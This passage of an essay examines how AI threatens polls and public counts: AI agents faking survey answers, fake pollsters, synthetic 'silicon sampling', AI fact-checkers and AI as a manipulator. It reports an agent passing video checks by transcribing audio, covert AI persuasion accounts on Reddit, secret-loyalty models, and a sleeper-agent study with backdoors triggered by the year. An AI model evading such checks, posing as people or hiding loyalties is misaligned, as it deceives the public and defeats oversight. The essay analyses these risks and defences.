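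This study is the best evidence here that AI agents were still rare, but Prolific paid for it and has not let outsiders test the detector. In Prolific's own trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed. Most of those agents were ordinary commercial products, and a manipulator would use one built to escape detection. Even 1 percent of a 1,600-person poll is 16 answers. If they all favoured one side, they could overturn a lead of just under a point, though people who fake answers for money have no reason to coordinate like that.

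### Which defences and sampling methods hold up

Some newer checks stop many agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98 percent of Prolific's participants passed a video check, compared with 17 percent of AI agents. At that rate, a manipulator would have to send about 300 fakes to get 52 through. But Westwood reports that the agent passed video checks easily by transcribing the sound and describing a still image every three seconds, so the result probably depends on the video and the agent.

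Detecting AI respondents from their answers is less reliable. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), existing detectors did little better than chance when an agent with an invented identity completed the whole survey. Given one person and one agent, a new method that looks for patterns across all of a respondent's answers would pick out the agent about 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for existing detectors. At that accuracy, a pollster who removed every flagged respondent would lose many real ones.

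Checking identities can also remove genuine respondents. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three ways of removing insincere respondents from an online survey of 11,114 Americans. None worked reliably, and matching names to a national voter file made the results less accurate because it removed genuine respondents. A personhood credential might exclude invented people while removing fewer real ones, but its holder could still let an AI model fill in the survey.

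Choosing respondents at random is a stronger defence. Westwood thinks that polls that recruit through randomly chosen addresses or telephone numbers are probably immune, and that polls open to anyone who clicks a link are most at risk. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), someone with five AI-run accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month from polls that anyone can join, while a member of Pew's panel, which recruits by post, could make about $22.

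Pew runs such a panel, so it has an interest in the comparison. A political manipulator wouldn't care about the $22. The main obstacle would be that nobody can volunteer for the panel. To get 52 fakes into a sample, the manipulator would have to reach 52 households that Pew had happened to pick. Individual members could still use AI to write their answers, but without coordination they would be unlikely to push the result in one direction.

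Polling bodies doubted open online panels long before AI agents appeared. In *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer (2026) reminded members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) that it advises against calling these panels representative and considers it misleading to give them a margin of sampling error.

### An excuse to dismiss honest polls

Suppose news of AI-written answers and invented polls lowers the newcomer's trust in her town's pollster from 0.9 to 0.8. If the pollster then reports that the crowd supporting the waterworks sale is fake, she will be 63 percent sure that it is, instead of 74 percent. This can happen even if the pollster has changed nothing and the poll contains no fake answers, so a manipulator can benefit from the possibility of fake respondents without adding any to the poll.

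Something similar happened before the 2026 midterms. On October 20, Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had made up most of its results, two months after Median Strategies made a similar admission. Gulf News' *‘Fake’ pollsters hit US midterms* reports that the New York Times removed 15 Wedgewood surveys from its database. Trump called the newspaper "ARTIFICIAL" and presented the affair as proof of what he had faced from the beginning. AAPOR's president asked people not to confuse fraud with legitimate polling.

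Federal Communications Commission chairman Brendan Carr warned broadcasters about fake polls without naming one. Nine former commission chairs and senior officials from both parties called the warning an attempt to intimidate broadcasters into censoring themselves, according to UA.News' *FCC Chair Brendan Carr warns broadcasters over fake polls*. If broadcasters respond by showing fewer polls overall, honest counts will reach fewer people, whatever the public thinks of pollsters.

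It is not yet clear how far such attacks lower trust in honest polls. The nearest experimental evidence concerns scandals. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain some support by falsely calling a written report of a scandal misinformation, though this did not work when the report was a video. A poll is closer to a written report, since most people see only the figures.

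The invented polls may also have caused direct harm. On June 29 Wedgewood put Mallory McMorrow at 9 percent in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, with both rivals near or above 40. She suspended her campaign six days later and has since said that donations dried up after the poll. Ynet's *‘It killed us’* reports that several donors cited the survey when they withdrew support, but that other pollsters also had her trailing. Nobody can tell how much the fake result contributed.

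PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* reports that the main poll databases excluded one fake pollster, Median Strategies, because it would not say who ran it or how it worked. Asking for such basic information did not keep out a second fake, Wedgewood, and the confession came only after the polling site FiftyPlusOne examined Wedgewood's raw data. *A troubling trend of fake polls* (2026) warns that AI tools make it trivial to invent the documents and detailed tables that pollsters publish. Databases may therefore need to see raw data, or proof that interviews took place, before they accept a new firm.

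### Polls with no people in them

Some companies sell polls in which an AI model answers in place of the public, a practice they call silicon sampling. This is not fraud if the companies disclose it, but readers may not find out. Futurism's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* reports that Axios had to correct a story that cited a simulation by the firm Aaru as if real people had answered.

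The most thorough test is Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 detailed profiles of several thousand real panel members and had it simulate each member's answers to questions that the members had already answered. Over nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the real ones by 12 points on average.

| Share of US adults who | Real answers | Simulated answers |
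|---|---|---|
| Approved of Trump's performance, April 2026 | 34% | 46% |
| Thought immigration officers may cover their faces | 38% | 17% |
| Had heard a lot about data centers | 25% | 3% |
| Thought China gains more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| Knew a right that the First Amendment guarantees | 52% | 98% |

The trade figure, from Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), is an unintended fabricated consensus. On nearly half the questions, at least one answer got no simulated responses, so minorities in the real public were missing from the simulated one.

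Simulations also have trouble tracking changes in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that Trump's real approval fell from 37 percent in January to 34 percent in April, while the simulated figure stayed at 46 percent. Simulations may be even worse at exposing a false majority, since a model trained on the waterworks forum after the cascade might well predict that most of the town wants the sale.

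Simulated results also depend on the model. On some of the same questions, GPT-5.1 produced a public more extreme than the real one, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced a more moderate one. A dishonest pollster could run several models and publish only the most convenient result, much as researchers misled voters in the laboratory by publishing only the polls that favoured one candidate. Pew ran Opus on a low reasoning setting, and newer models may be more accurate, but pollsters would still have to ask real people to know whether a simulation is right about a new question.

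Whether simulated polls have damaged trust in polling is an open question. In *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling*, an essay carried by The Straits Times, Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht argue that such polls will sow distrust. Their fear is reasonable, especially if more outlets make Axios's mistake, but they do not measure any loss of trust.

### AI models as fact-checkers

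People often accept an AI model's corrections, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with trusting AI. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Some participants had chosen the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election, and reducing that belief is close to persuading someone to accept a headcount. A later experiment found about the same effect when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments seem to have mattered more than who made them.

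A short verdict gives people less to judge for themselves, so its source can matter. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and Rand studied about 1.7 million requests for fact-checks that users of X sent to the AI models Grok and Perplexity in 2025. Republicans were more likely to ask Grok, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. In an accompanying experiment with about 1,600 Americans, the models' verdicts changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, Republicans and Democrats responded differently. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Horne's earlier finding that people who distrust the news responded well to an AI label may therefore not hold for an AI model with a famous owner.

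The verdicts were only moderately accurate. On a sample of 100 posts, each model on X agreed with human fact-checkers a little more than half the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. Both models rated posts by Republicans as false more often than posts by Democrats. The ratings alone cannot show whether this reflects bias in the models or a real difference in the posts.

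In 2025, Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to rate 24 models' answers to political questions. Members of both parties thought most of the models leaned left. Telling the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted. The study measured how slanted the answers seemed, which is what matters for acceptance, but an answer that seems neutral can still be wrong.

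An AI model that relies on published polls can also repeat a fake one. For *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (2026), Innovating for the Public Good monitored how six AI products and ordinary Google Search answered voters' questions about 63 close midterm races. Wedgewood's invented figures appeared in answers about 15 of those races. The New York Times had also repeated them, so a voter who checked the newspaper's figures with a chatbot might have received confirmation from the same false source.

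### One verifier, one target

Whoever controls a model can change its verdicts for every user at once. In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions contained a line to make it ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Both changes were obvious enough for users to notice, but one that affected only questions about a single election might have lasted longer.

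Suppose a manipulator has a 10 percent chance of capturing any given verifier. If the whole country relies on one AI model, there is a 10 percent chance that everybody receives the manipulator's verdicts. If people compare five verifiers that must be captured separately, the manipulator has less than a 1 percent chance of capturing three or more. Five apps that run on the same model, like polling firms with one owner, provide little of this protection.

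Unlike a published poll, a chatbot also answers each person privately, so the shopkeeper who learns that most of her town opposes the sale cannot tell whether her customers received the same answer. A captured model could even give them different ones. Publishing the verdict and its evidence on a public page would deal with both problems and let rivals check the verdict.

### AI as the manipulator

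Experiments have shown that AI models can persuade people and can pose as many people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to about 50 percent more effective, and the more persuasive versions also tended to make more false claims. However, the participants had agreed to a conversation, and people can ignore an unsolicited political message, as the voters around Houston may have done.

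Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts that posed as people, including a trauma counsellor, on a Reddit debating forum for several months. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, and users seem not to have noticed until the researchers told the moderators. The accounts argued separately, so the experiment did not test whether they could create a false majority.

Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to be used to discredit a national counter, but this is still hypothetical. Each part of the scenario is plausible, since Trump's video lowered trust in elections at least briefly and AI can produce such messages cheaply. But neither fact shows that an AI-run campaign would outdo the politicians who already attack counters on television.

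Capture by an AI system is even more speculative. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes models with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve an institution while serving whoever had tampered with them. The paper is mainly about governments and armies, but a statistical agency that let such a model clean its data or adjust its estimates would face the same danger, and its staff might sincerely vouch for the false figures.

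One laboratory result makes hidden loyalties credible. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the experiment does not show that a model would develop such a plan by itself. There is no documented case of an AI system taking over a national counter, either for a human manipulator or for its own purposes.

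An agency can guard against this without knowing how likely it is. If the waterworks town's pollster collects answers on paper and uses an AI model to add them up, the town can keep the forms and have both sides check a random sample by hand, as officials do in a risk-limiting audit. They would catch a large error in the total whether it came from a disloyal model, a dishonest pollster or smudged forms.
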